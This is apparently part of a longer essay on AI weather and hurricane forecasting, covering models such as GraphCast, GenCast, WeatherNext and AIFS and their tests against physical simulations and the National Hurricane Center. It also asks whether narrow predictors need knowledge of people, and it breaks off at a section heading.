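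Squared error can favor a blurred forecast over a realistic one. Suppose a storm will hit one of two towns, with equal chances, and bring winds of 30 meters per second there and 10 in the other town. A forecast that picks a town is exactly right half the time and wrong by 20 the other half, for an average squared error of 200. A forecast of 20 for both towns is always wrong by 10, for an average of 100, so it scores better even though it describes weather that cannot happen. GraphCast's forecasts become blurrier at longer lead times, while storms in a physical simulation stay sharp. To check whether blurring explained GraphCast's advantage, Lam and colleagues blurred both systems' forecasts by the amount that gave each its best score. GraphCast still scored better on 88.0% of the targets.

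An AI ensemble avoids the blurring by producing many sharp forecasts instead of one average. The usual measure of an ensemble is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better:

CRPS = average distance from the forecasts to the outcome − ½ × average distance between pairs of forecasts.

If half of a large ensemble predicts 30 meters per second for the first town and half predicts 10, the score is 10 − ½ × 10 = 5 whichever outcome occurs, while a single forecast of 20 scores 10.

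GenCast, a later Google DeepMind model, produces such ensembles with a diffusion model, the type of model AlphaFold 3 uses to predict the positions of atoms. It generates one possible state of the atmosphere 12 hours ahead, then repeats this step until the forecast reaches 15 days. Each forecast in the ensemble uses different random noise. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet, 2023) reports that the model beat ENS on 97.4% of 1,320 targets and took eight minutes to generate an ensemble.

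Each test compared the model with a physical simulation rather than with human forecasters, who could not predict 236 million values by hand. GraphCast and GenCast are superhuman only in the sense that they beat the best forecasting software a leading institution had built over several decades.

### Operational models in 2026

Weather agencies now run AI models every day alongside physical ones. ECMWF began issuing single forecasts from its own model, AIFS, in February 2025, and announced the ensemble version that July (ECMWF, 2025). The current ensemble, described in ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2*, went live on 12 May 2026. It produces 51 forecasts four times a day, each covering 15 days. ECMWF upgraded its physical model on the same day. It also stopped its experimental runs of several outside AI models, including GraphCast, according to its technical notes.

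The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) introduced three systems in December 2025. The first, AIGFS, is a single-forecast model fine-tuned from a Google DeepMind model. TechSpot reports that it takes about 40 minutes to produce a 16-day forecast and uses 0.3% of the computing that NOAA's physical model needs. According to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025), the second system, an AI ensemble, extended forecast skill by 18 to 24 hours in early results. The third, a hybrid ensemble of AI and physical forecasts, consistently beat both of its parts, so the physical model probably still captures something that the AI misses.

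Google's WeatherNext 2 followed GenCast in November 2025, and WeatherNext 3 came out in September 2026. Like AIFS ENS, both were trained to minimize the CRPS directly. Rasp and colleagues, who developed WeatherNext 3, found it roughly 5% better than its predecessor on upper-air variables, equivalent to about six hours of lead time. In a live comparison from July 1 to August 11, 2026, it beat AIFS ENS v2 by about 10% on upper-air variables in the first week of the forecast. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) also cites live evaluations by the company Brightband that rank it as the most accurate global model.

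WeatherNext 3 has flaws that no physical simulation would have. Individual rain forecasts show faint hexagons from the model's mesh, and temperature forecasts for weather stations can jump every six hours. Training scores each place and time separately, so it hardly penalizes errors that appear only across several places or times.

### Forecasts made directly from observations

GraphCast needs an analysis produced by another system as its starting point. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on data assimilated with physical models, and say that it should not be seen as a replacement for conventional forecasting. GraphCast was not given the physics as equations, but much of it was already in the training data, ERA5. For example, ERA5 gives a physically plausible wind for every point over the Southern Ocean, including the many points where nobody measured the wind.

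Several groups are trying to do without the analysis. The best-known attempt is Aardvark Weather, which uses raw observations to produce a global forecast on a coarse grid. It was developed by a team led by the University of Cambridge. In results published in 2025, it beat NOAA's physical model on many variables with only a fraction of the observations, but did not generally beat HRES. It had also learned from ERA5, so it needed a physical model for training but not for forecasting. AIFS-DOP, an ECMWF system from 2026, goes further by predicting future observations from past ones alone. Rasp and colleagues call the results of such work promising, but note that most of these global systems are not operational or have a lower resolution than physical models.

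WeatherNext 3 combines the two approaches. The latest analysis available to forecasters is always 6 to 12 hours old, so the model also takes in satellite images about an hour old and issues a new forecast every hour. The hourly updates give its rain forecasts two to three hours of extra lead time. The developers also trained it to predict readings from thousands of weather stations, holding out 5% of the land stations for testing. At the held-out airport stations, its temperature error at short lead times was up to 30% lower than WeatherNext 2's and 40% lower than that of ENS. For rain, the improvement over earlier models was up to 60% when measured against a NASA satellite product, but only 10% when measured against rain gauges.

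Using real observations introduced strong biases in regions with few weather stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas, because most stations are where people live. The developers fixed this by adding 2,000 artificial stations per hour at random locations, with readings taken from the physical model's analyses.

### Artificial disturbances and missing butterflies

In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) tested whether Huawei's Pangu-Weather, an AI model similar to GraphCast, had learned how air moves or only which weather maps tend to follow which. They started with an average atmosphere for the season, canceled the model's tendency to drift away from it, and added a disturbance in one place. The effects spread outward at realistic speeds. The researchers had expected the whole globe to respond at once, because nothing in training had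 taught the model that effects take time to travel.

The hardest test started with an area of low pressure over the North Pacific without the winds that normally circle it. Air should first flow toward the low, and the Earth's rotation should then turn the flow until it runs around the low. In Pangu-Weather, the added wind reached about 5 meters per second after one hour and 10 after three, and it kept turning clockwise. After six hours it ran nearly parallel to the lines of equal pressure. The model is unlikely to have copied this from an example, since real weather almost never contains such an imbalance.

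In another test, Hakim and Masanam placed weak low-pressure systems in the tropical Atlantic. Those less than about 5 hectopascals below normal pressure did not intensify, while stronger ones grew into hurricanes. When they removed all the moisture from the air, even a strong one decayed. They compared all these results with theory and earlier research, not with a physical model running the same experiments, so they could confirm only the general behavior. The details are less reliable. *On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023) found that Pangu-Weather's winds and pressures became less consistent with each other as a forecast went on.

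In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig found a more fundamental gap: when they gave Pangu-Weather starting states with tiny differences, the differences grew far too slowly. In a physical simulation, very small errors grow much faster than large ones, because they begin in small, fast processes such as clouds and then spread to larger scales. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, and it would limit forecasts even if measurements were almost perfect. In 2026, Selz and Craig found the same flaw in models with very different designs, including GenCast. The flaw has little effect on everyday forecasts, because starting errors of a more ordinary size grow at similar rates in AI and physical models.

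In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the flaw to training data that leave out small and fast processes. They tested this on a simple mathematical model of the atmosphere with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones, training twelve networks of the same design on data that varied in completeness. The network trained on the most complete data reproduced the rapid growth of tiny errors, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of the network trained on the least complete data.

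The official versions of Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. The version that steps 24 hours at a time stayed skillful for 9.3 days. The one-hour version had more realistic error growth but stayed skillful for only 2.0 days. This drop may also have a simpler cause, since the one-hour version has to run 24 times to forecast one day and can add a new error each time.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to run the weather backward. One remained skillful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. A physical simulation run backward fails almost immediately, because friction and mixing destroy information about earlier states. The networks avoid this by leaving out the small scales where most of this information is lost.

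Extra detail can apparently make a real network's predictions worse, although it never hurts an ideal predictor. If Hassanzadeh and colleagues are right, AI models forecast large weather systems so well partly because they do not model the whole atmosphere. That would be hard to reconcile with the idea that better prediction always pushes a system toward a fuller model of the world.

### Storms and records outside the training data

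In 2025, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues tested whether a model trained only on weaker storms can predict strong ones. They trained versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. For one version, they removed all category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones from the training data. It predicted ordinary weather about as well as the full version but could not accurately forecast category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. When the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast them there with some skill, probably because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

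Newer models do well on severe storms when their training data include such storms. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones, and the two operational ensembles had a larger advantage over ECMWF's ensemble near the storms than over the globe as a whole. This result doesn't answer Sun's question about storms stronger than any in the training data.

How well AI models forecast record-breaking weather is more disputed. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) examined cases in which heat, cold or wind exceeded the local record for 1979 to 2017. In 2020 alone there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, according to Physics World. The AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi underestimated both how often records were broken and by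 how much, and their errors were larger when the record was broken by a wider margin. The physics-based model HRES did better. Zhang told the University of Geneva that AI models behave "as if they had an implicit ceiling" at the extremes of their training data.

But the three AI models in that study all give single forecasts, and a single forecast close to the average of the possible outcomes will miss most records even if the model represents record-breaking weather perfectly. If the local record is 40°C and the best possible forecast for tomorrow is 38°C with a typical error of 1.5°C, the chance of a new record is about 9%. A model that has to give one number will predict 38°C, and if the record is broken, the model will appear unable to forecast temperatures above the old record. An ensemble of 50 forecasts would have four or five above 40°C.

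*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2 and a small version of GenCast, on 2022 weather over land. It scored them with a form of the CRPS that counts only the part of a forecast beyond the old record and penalizes both missed records and false alarms. The table shows how much better the four models scored than ENS on heat. In the last column, the threshold is the old record plus twice the normal year-to-year variation in that month's extreme.

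| Lead time | Beyond the old record | Far beyond the old record |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 18.0% to 34.4% | 55.1% to 61.7% |
| 10 days | 1.9% to 10.1% | 26.0% to 45.8% |

A hard ceiling would have made the advantage shrink as the threshold rose. But only 28 cases of heat went far beyond the record, and some of those may belong to the same heat wave. Much of the advantage also came from fewer false alarms, since ENS predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. In the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's overall score two days ahead was 17.9% worse than ENS's. Results for wind were mixed, and the small GenCast did worse than ENS throughout.

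The results also depend on the reference data. When Van Velthoven and colleagues judged the forecasts against the starting states of HRES instead of ERA5, three of the four AI models generally lost their lead on heat at the old record, though they mostly regained it at higher thresholds. Weather stations provide a more independent check. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) report in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that station data confirm the advantage of AI ensembles on record heat in every region and at every lead time they examined.

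Much of the disagreement about how well AI models forecast extremes is due to differences in scoring. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found that HRES predicts records far more often than AI models that give single forecasts. This raises its score when researchers look only at records that occurred, and lowers it when false alarms count heavily. It also found that the models contained similar amounts of information about extremes.

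The ceiling therefore seems to come mostly from comparing single forecasts, at least for heat. But a record temperature in one town may be ordinary in another, so global training data may include it many times. Sun and colleagues ran a stricter test of extrapolation by removing a whole class of storms from the training data, and the failure in that test still stands. The remedies Zhang's team proposes would all add knowledge about the atmosphere, not about people: simulated extremes in the training data, methods from extreme-value statistics, and hybrids of AI and physics (KIT, 2026).

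### Why today's weather is nearly enough

Weather forecasting is one of the clearest cases of input sufficiency. Over a few days, the atmosphere's future depends almost entirely on its present state, the land and sea surface below it, and sunlight, which astronomers can calculate in advance. While designing GraphCast, Lam and colleagues found that two past states gave better forecasts than one, but that a third, from 12 hours earlier, did not help enough to justify the extra computer memory. This is a small piece of direct evidence of input sufficiency, since most facts about the rest of the world should add even less than the third state did.

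People affect the weather. Cities hold heat, irrigation moistens the air, and smoke blocks sunlight. Most of these effects are already reflected in today's temperature and humidity. GraphCast can also learn that a certain grid point is usually warm at night without representing cities.

Slow changes in the climate are a partial exception. Lam and colleagues trained versions of GraphCast on data ending in 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2020, and tested them on 2021 weather. More recent data improved the forecasts, perhaps because it reflected climate change and natural cycles such as El Niño. A model of the world economy and its emissions could also help in principle, but adding a few more years of weather records is much easier. A sudden shock such as a huge volcanic eruption could matter more, since GraphCast has no variable for ash.

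Forecasts still become uncertain after a week or two, so the input leaves much about the later weather undetermined. Most of the missing information is about details of the air and the surface that are too small or too remote to measure, and knowing what people think or plan would not supply it. At lead times of weeks or months, the ocean and the soil matter more, but these are also physical systems that instruments can observe.

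Knowledge of people becomes important when someone has to act on the forecast. Google tells WeatherNext 3 users to rely on official agencies for severe weather warnings.

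## Hurricane forecasts: a model against the National Hurricane Center

GraphCast and its successors beat physical simulations. In hurricane forecasting, a narrow prediction system also competes with human forecasters. The National Hurricane Center (NHC), part of NOAA, publishes forecasts for every tropical storm and hurricane in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific, and scores them after the season. Google DeepMind's cyclone model was first used in the 2025 season, when it predicted storm paths more accurately than the NHC at most lead times.

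### How the Center makes and scores a forecast

Every six hours, the Center predicts a storm's position and highest sustained wind at eight times between 12 hours and five days ahead. Its forecasters start from the output of many computer models (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026, *Forecast Verification Report*). Some are physical simulations of the whole globe or one region, and others are statistical models based on how past storms behaved. Consensus models combine the forecasts of several models. The simplest average them, while a more elaborate one, HCCA, weights each model by its past performance and corrects for its usual biases.

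Large simulations finish too late to be used directly. The main American model takes about four hours to run, but the Center has to publish its forecast within three. Forecasters therefore take the run from six hours earlier and shift its track to pass through the storm's current position. The Center compares only the versions of each model that are available in time.

After a storm, analysts review the observations and draw a "best track," a smoothed record of the storm's position and strength. The track error is the distance between the predicted position and the best track. The intensity error is the difference in wind speed, in knots (one knot is 1.85 kilometers per hour). Because some seasons are harder to forecast than others, the Center also calculates skill:

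skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error.

For tracks, the baseline is a simple program that uses the storm's current motion and the usual behavior of past storms, but no information about the surrounding atmosphere. In the Atlantic in 2025, the program's two-day forecasts were off by an average of 353 kilometers and the Center's by 99, giving the Center a skill of 72%.

### One model for track and strength

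Large air currents steer a cyclone, while its strength depends heavily on small-scale processes around its core. Forecasters have therefore used coarse global models for tracks and detailed regional models for intensity. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a single AI model that predicts both, along with how far the winds extend. The company trained it on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and expert-reviewed records of nearly 5,000 past storms.

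The model forecasts the global weather and the cyclone together, up to 15 days ahead. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) explains that it produces an ensemble by varying the network itself in ways learned during training. Each forecast takes less than a minute on one specialized chip. Google DeepMind ran 50 forecasts at a time in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026, so that the ensemble would include rare outcomes such as sudden strengthening.

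The underlying method, like WeatherNext 3, scores each place separately during training. Yet *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* found that wind and pressure were related about as realistically in the method's storms as in those of GenCast, which learns to predict whole weather maps. So a network can learn relationships that its training score doesn't directly reward. This lends some support to the whole-world claim, although wind and pressure are two properties of the same air.

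The model's grid points are 28 kilometers apart, much too far to show a hurricane's core in detail. Even so, it predicts intensity well, and Google DeepMind calls how it does this an open research question. One plausible explanation is that the model learned from the recorded wind speeds of past storms, so it can estimate the peak wind without simulating every gust.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

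The table shows average track errors for 2025 in kilometers, converted from the Center's figures in nautical miles. For each ocean and lead time, both columns cover the same set of forecasts.

| Lead time | Atlantic: Center | Atlantic: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: Center | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 58 | 49 | 51 | 51 |
| 2 days | 91 | 77 | 76 | 72 |
| 3 days | 151 | 123 | 97 | 84 |
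| 4 days | 211 | 207 | 144 | 105 |
| 5 days | 312 | 321 | 207 | 162 |

In the Atlantic, the model's error was 18% lower than the Center's for forecasts three days ahead, though Cangialosi and colleagues call its short-range lead slight. At five days, the Center did slightly better than the model in the Atlantic, and the HCCA consensus beat both. The five-day figures are the least certain because they cover only 59 Atlantic and 49 Pacific forecasts, many of them for the same few storms.

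Human forecasters did better on intensity. In the Atlantic, the average errors of the Center and the model never differed by more than 1.5 knots, and each was more accurate at some lead times. In the eastern Pacific, the Center was more accurate at every lead time, by up to 2.7 knots. It was also better than the models at predicting rapid intensification, a rise of at least 30 knots within 24 hours, but that comparison covers 2023 to 2025, and DeepMind's model was in use only in 2025.

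The model's lead over the Center in five-day track forecasts looked larger in 2026. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that through September 6, DeepMind's five-day track errors were as much as 30% lower than the Center's for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific combined. The two forecast intensity about equally well, and HCCA did best.

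Those figures come largely from the Pacific. WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026) lists 20 named storms in the eastern Pacific for the whole season but only 10 in the Atlantic, which had no hurricane until October 7. In 2025, the model was already 22% to 27% ahead in four- and five-day forecasts for the eastern Pacific. Its larger overall lead in 2026 may therefore be partly due to where the storms formed.

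In mid-October, preliminary figures still showed the model ahead on track forecasts in both oceans. The Center published its full verification of the 2025 season at the end of March 2026, so its verification of the 2026 season may appear in spring 2027.

### Hurricane Isaias

Isaias was the Atlantic's only hurricane of 2026. While it was still in the Gulf, physical models favored a weak, slow storm that would come ashore near Louisiana or Mississippi. AI models predicted a stronger, faster one heading for Alabama or the Florida Panhandle. Isaias reached winds of 120 miles per hour and struck near Destin, Florida, on October 9 as a Category 2 hurricane.

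*New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes an early analysis by the weather company HurriLab. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours and came closest to the right place. The main European and American physical ensembles predicted landfall too far west and at least a day too late. Predicting landfall too late is dangerous because the storm may arrive before people who plan to leave on the last day have left.

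HurriLab ranked the ensembles by a version of the energy score, which extends the CRPS to positions on a map. DeepMind's models came first, followed by the European and American AI ensembles and then the physics-based ones.

Michael Brennan, the Center's director, told Meszaros (2026) in an interview for *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that the Center forecast Hurricane Isaias's strength better than DeepMind's model did. One hurricane is weak evidence, but this result fits the 2025 season, when the model had a clearer advantage on track than on intensity.

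### Forecasters who use the model

The Center's forecasters began using AI models in live operations in 2025, so some of the skill in the official forecast now comes from DeepMind's model, and the two are no longer independent. For Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica that October, the Center's track forecast four days before landfall was off by 20 kilometers. NOAA found that the Center's track forecasts for Melissa were more accurate than those of nearly every model, but that DeepMind's were comparable or slightly better. Google DeepMind says its model also helped the Center predict the storm's rapid strengthening.

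Forecasters combined the model's track with those of other models and adjusted the result, which led to a larger average error at most lead times than copying the model's track would have. This was reasonable in 2025, since nobody knew how well a new model would perform.

Averaging usually helps because the models' errors partly cancel. Suppose that one model has a typical east–west error of 100 kilometers and another has 140. If their errors are independent, the average of the two forecasts has a typical error of

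½ √(100² + 140²) = 86 kilometers,

which is better than either model alone. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both models start from the same flawed analysis, the result is

½ √(100² + 140² + 2 × 0.8 × 100 × 140) = 114 kilometers.

The average is now less accurate than the better model. These numbers are invented, but they show how averaging, though sensible, can make a forecast worse when one model becomes more accurate than the rest. Forecasters can give the best model more weight in a consensus, but only after enough storms to identify it.

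The Center's experts also influenced the model. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Google's engineers worked closely with scientists at the Center and at Colorado State University. The co-authors of Google's *Nature* paper on the model include Cangialosi and Martinez, who led the Center's 2025 verification; James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center who compiled the 2026 figures; and Wallace Hogsett, HurriLab's founder. The people who score the model therefore have a stake in it, but Cangialosi and Martinez also had reason to want the Center's own forecasts to look good. Others can recalculate the track errors, which are simple distances.

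DeepMind's model is superhuman at predicting hurricane tracks in the sense that its forecasts over two seasons were more accurate than those of the National Hurricane Center, a leading expert institution, at most lead times. The Center's experts had many models available, including DeepMind's. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the expert-level version of the whole-world claim than the fact that GraphCast outperformed a simulation.

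### Weak storms and hybrid forecasts

Other AI models predict tracks well but make storms much too weak. In tests on 2025 cyclones, ECMWF's single-forecast model, AIFS, underestimated wind speeds by almost 29 knots on average. An error that large would turn a 100-knot Category 3 hurricane into a Category 1. *Revealing the Potential of Learnable Perturbation Ensemble Forecast Model for Tropical Cyclone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in the Chinese AI ensemble FuXi-ENS. Across 90 cyclones from 2018, FuXi-ENS predicted tracks better than ECMWF's physical ensemble did, but its storms were weaker.

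In *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) attribute the errors in intensity forecasts to both the coarse grid, which blurs the storm's core, and training that rewards a smooth average. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* examines another possible cause, the stage of training in which the model learns to forecast several steps ahead. The smoothing in AIFS helps it forecast tracks accurately but makes the extremes it forecasts too weak.

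The correction that Maier-Gerber and colleagues introduced in August 2026 leaves AIFS unchanged and adds a second AI system. This system estimates the error in the intensity forecast from the storm's predicted track and strength and the predicted wind, temperature and humidity around it. The researchers trained it on cyclones from 2016 to 2024 and tested it on those of 2025. The average bias shrank from about −29 knots to −2, and the average error fell to around 11 knots, about the same as DeepMind's. During rapid intensification, the error fell from around 70 knots to 23.

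The correction uses only information already in the AIFS forecast, without satellite images or measurements of ocean heat. Much of what AIFS seemed to be missing about a storm's strength could therefore be inferred from its own weather maps. The second system needed examples of how such maps correspond to real wind speeds, rather than information about more of the world. As of August, the correction was still a prototype and did not yet cover the ensembles that hurricane forecasters prefer.

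Another approach lets an AI model steer a physical one. Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging*, added a correction to the equations of ECMWF's physical model:

rate of change = physics − (physical value − AI value) / 12 hours.

If the physical model's temperature is 1.2°C higher than the AI model's, the correction lowers it by 0.1°C per hour. The correction applies only to temperature and rotation in weather patterns more than about 2,000 kilometers across. These patterns steer storms, while the physical model still calculates the smaller features that determine a storm's strength.

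They ran 50 hybrid forecasts a day from October 2025 to May 2026. Between three and six days ahead, the tracks improved by the equivalent of 12 to 24 hours of lead time. Intensity forecasts stayed about the same, with storms 10 to 15 knots too weak. ECMWF's AI ensemble had the best tracks of the three systems, but its storms were 23 to 30 knots too weak. The hybrid gained its advantage by combining two descriptions of the same atmosphere, each better at a different scale.

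### Steady forecasts and warnings

The Center's forecasters aim for more than the smallest average error. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had substantially lower track errors than the Center. But Lowry notes that the model's early forecasts jumped around, while the Center changed its forecast gradually.

Suppose a new model run moves the predicted landfall 100 kilometers east, and the forecaster moves the official track only 50. If the shift is real, the official track is still 50 kilometers too far west. If the next run moves back, officials have avoided telling a town to prepare and then reversing that advice six hours later. Moving the track only partway can even reduce the error when most of the shifts between runs are noise. But according to Lowry, the Center accepts some loss of accuracy for a steadier forecast that is easier to act on. Cangialosi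 and colleagues found that over 2023 to 2025, the Center's forecasts four and five days ahead were steadier than those of HCCA and three leading physical models.

Forecasters also issue watches about 48 hours before dangerous winds or flooding from the sea may arrive, and warnings about 36 hours before. Brennan describes their work as translating a hurricane forecast into the hazards people need to pay attention to. The same track can pose very different dangers to a hotel on high ground and a mobile home beside an inlet. Local officials then decide whether to order an evacuation.

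Under a simple rule, an evacuation is worthwhile when the probability of a hit exceeds C/L, where C is the cost of evacuating and L is the loss it would prevent if the storm hit. With invented figures of $20 million for C and $400 million for L, the threshold is 5%. DeepMind's thousand forecasts can help estimate the probability, but they can't determine how much risk a community should accept or how many residents will leave when officials tell them to.

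### Predictions that change what they predict

Publishing a hurricane forecast does not change the hurricane's path. For a given state of the atmosphere,

P(track | atmosphere, published forecast) = P(track | atmosphere).

A forecaster can therefore assume that the forecast won't change the storm's track. The model learns from thousands of past storms and needs no data on what anyone predicted about them or whether the public believed the predictions.

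Evacuations are different, because people respond to what they hear. Suppose that 90% of drivers would take the coastal highway if nobody published a traffic forecast. If officials predict that a share q will take it, some drivers choose another road, and the actual share is 0.9 − 0.6q. A forecast of 90% then leads to only 36% on the highway. The forecast that comes true is the solution of

q = 0.9 − 0.6q,

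which is about 56%. To find it, officials need to know how drivers react to forecasts. And a forecast that comes true is not necessarily the most useful one, since the aim is to get everyone out in time.

Human reactions can still affect storm forecasts indirectly. When a storm threatens land, reconnaissance aircraft often fly into it to collect extra measurements. Cangialosi and colleagues think this helps explain why the Center's track forecasts are more accurate while US coastal watches and warnings are in effect. The flights give the next forecast better input but don't move the storm, so a track model can use the measurements without information about why people took them.

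Predicting the track is one subtask in the domain of protecting people from storms, and a system can master it without a model of people. Success in the whole domain depends on how people respond to warnings. An AI that chose warnings to save as many lives as possible would have to account for the effects of its own messages, including whether a false alarm this year makes residents less likely to leave next year. It would need something much closer to the knowledge of people and of its own situation expected under the whole-world claim.

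Even so, such a system might need only a fairly simple estimate of how many people leave after each kind of warning. Large hurricanes rarely hit any one town, so it would have few local examples to learn from, and broader knowledge of human behavior could help. It would still have no obvious need to model its own hardware or the possibility that somebody could switch it off.

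## Forecasts for weeks, seasons and decades

Forecasters predict quantities such as temperature and rainfall days to decades ahead, and the further ahead they look, the more of the world affects them. The weather a few days ahead depends almost entirely on the present atmosphere, while the climate in 2100 depends partly on how much coal people burn before then. Forecasting is therefore a good place to see when a narrow prediction system would start to need knowledge of people.

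### The two-week limit

Edward Lorenz, the MIT meteorologist who founded modern chaos theory, argued in 1969 that detailed forecasts have a limit that better measurements can't remove. If all errors doubled at the same rate, halving the starting error would always gain the same amount of time, and forecasts could in principle reach as far ahead as anyone liked. The butterfly effect rules this out, because the smallest errors grow fastest. Suppose that errors in weather features 500 kilometers across take five days (an invented figure) to spoil features twice that size. In a simplified version of Lorenz's model, the same step takes only 0.63 times as long whenever the size halves. Getting the 250-kilometer features right then gains another 3.2 days, the next halving gains 2.0, and even infinitely fine measurements give a total of only

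5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 5 / (1 − 0.63) = 13.5 days.

The usual figure of two weeks predates this argument. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early simulation of the atmosphere. Lorenz later acknowledged that his 1969 model left out some of the processes that drive real storms. In more recent simulations, the limit is 15 to 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

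### Why averages last longer

The limit applies to the weather on a particular day. Forecasters can still predict that a month or season will probably be warmer than usual, because some influences on the weather change slowly. During an El Niño, unusually warm water in the tropical Pacific shifts winds and rainfall around the globe for months. Dry soil heats up quickly because little of the sun's energy goes into evaporating water. Sea ice keeps the ocean from warming the air above. In winter, strong winds circle the pole in the stratosphere, the layer above most weather. These winds sometimes break down, and cold air often reaches Europe or North America in the following weeks.

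Suppose such an influence warms a season by 1°C, while ordinary weather typically varies by 4°C. A given day then has only a 60% chance of being warmer than usual. But if the weather changes about every five days, a 90-day season contains 18 independent spells, and the typical noise in the seasonal average falls to 4/√18 = 0.94°C. The season as a whole then has an 86% chance of being warmer than usual.

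Weather is hard to forecast two to six weeks ahead. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) explains that most of the information in the starting state is lost after about two weeks, while the influence of the ocean and the land is still weak. Much of the remaining predictability comes from breakdowns of the polar winds and from the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a region of tropical storms that moves eastward around the globe over one to two months.

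### AI forecasts for the third and fourth weeks

In October 2026, Judah Cohen of MIT and colleagues published an AI system for subseasonal forecasting in *Nature*. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026) calls the method probabilistic bias correction. The system corrects another model's forecasts in two ways, without simulating the atmosphere itself. One correction uses past forecasts to learn how that model tends to err at each place and time of year. The other blends the forecast with recent observations and long-term averages. The system then averages the two results.

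It predicts the average temperature, total precipitation and average air pressure for days 19–25 and days 26–32. For each place, it gives the probability of each of five ranges, set so that past weather fell into each equally often. The baseline, called climatology, always gives each range 20%. A forecast's error measures how far its probabilities were from the range that occurred. As in the hurricane scores, skill is the share of the baseline's error that the forecast removes, but a perfect score here is 1 instead of 100.

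Scores in this field are low. A forecaster who gave the five ranges probabilities of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%, sometimes in that order and sometimes in reverse, would score only 0.08 even if those probabilities were exactly right. From 2016 to 2024, ECMWF's physical ensemble, after its routine correction, scored 0.07 to 0.10 for temperature, 0.06 to 0.11 for pressure and close to zero for precipitation. The new method raised the temperature scores by 26% to 37% and the pressure scores by 16% to 32%, and made the precipitation scores consistently positive. It also doubled the average score of ECMWF's own AI model for forecasts this far ahead, which was only 0.03.

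These gains are useful to a farmer or a power company that makes many decisions over the years, but they don't make the forecast for any one week reliable. MIT's announcement, Winn's *Researchers improve weather forecasts looking two to six weeks out* (2026), reports that forecasts in this range now beat climatology for the first time, but ECMWF's corrected forecasts had already done so for temperature and pressure.

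A live competition, like the blind tests of protein prediction, gives stronger evidence than tests on past weather. In August 2025, ECMWF launched the AI Weather Quest, in which teams submit weekly global forecasts for the third and fourth weeks ahead. Cohen's team entered a combination of two corrected forecasts, which came first for all three variables at both lead times from September to November 2025, ahead of 34 teams and the physical models of six weather agencies. Joshua Talib, a co-author of the paper, helps run the competition, but ECMWF publishes the scoring programs, so others can check the results.

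Systems without physical simulation did less well. *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) reports that over the first two seasons, the best of these systems rarely improved significantly on ECMWF's physical model except for precipitation. The few entries that clearly beat the leading physical models used physical forecasts as input. More models beat climatology as the year went on, but ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) attributes most of the increase to new entrants rather than to improvements in established models. It also notes periods of especially high skill during the current El Niño, which would be expected if the skill comes from slow influences.

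Purely data-driven models have since caught up in ECMWF's own tests. AIFS-SUBS, which ECMWF began running experimentally in real time in late 2026, matches the physical ensemble from the second to the sixth week and predicts the storm activity of the Madden–Julian Oscillation about eight days further ahead. To reach this range, the developers adapted ECMWF's 15-day AI model. They switched from 6-hour to 24-hour steps, so that fewer errors build up, and added more levels of the stratosphere and the heat that the Earth radiates to space, which helps to track tropical storms. They did not need to add anything about human activity.

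The correction method needs even less information. Guan and colleagues list only forecasts, recent observations and long-term averages as inputs. MIT's *Decoding the Arctic to predict winter weather* credits the competition win partly to Arctic indicators that Cohen has refined over decades, but those indicators are not among the listed inputs. Snow and sea ice can still affect the result through the physical model whose forecasts the method corrects.

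### Thirty-day forecasts with hindsight

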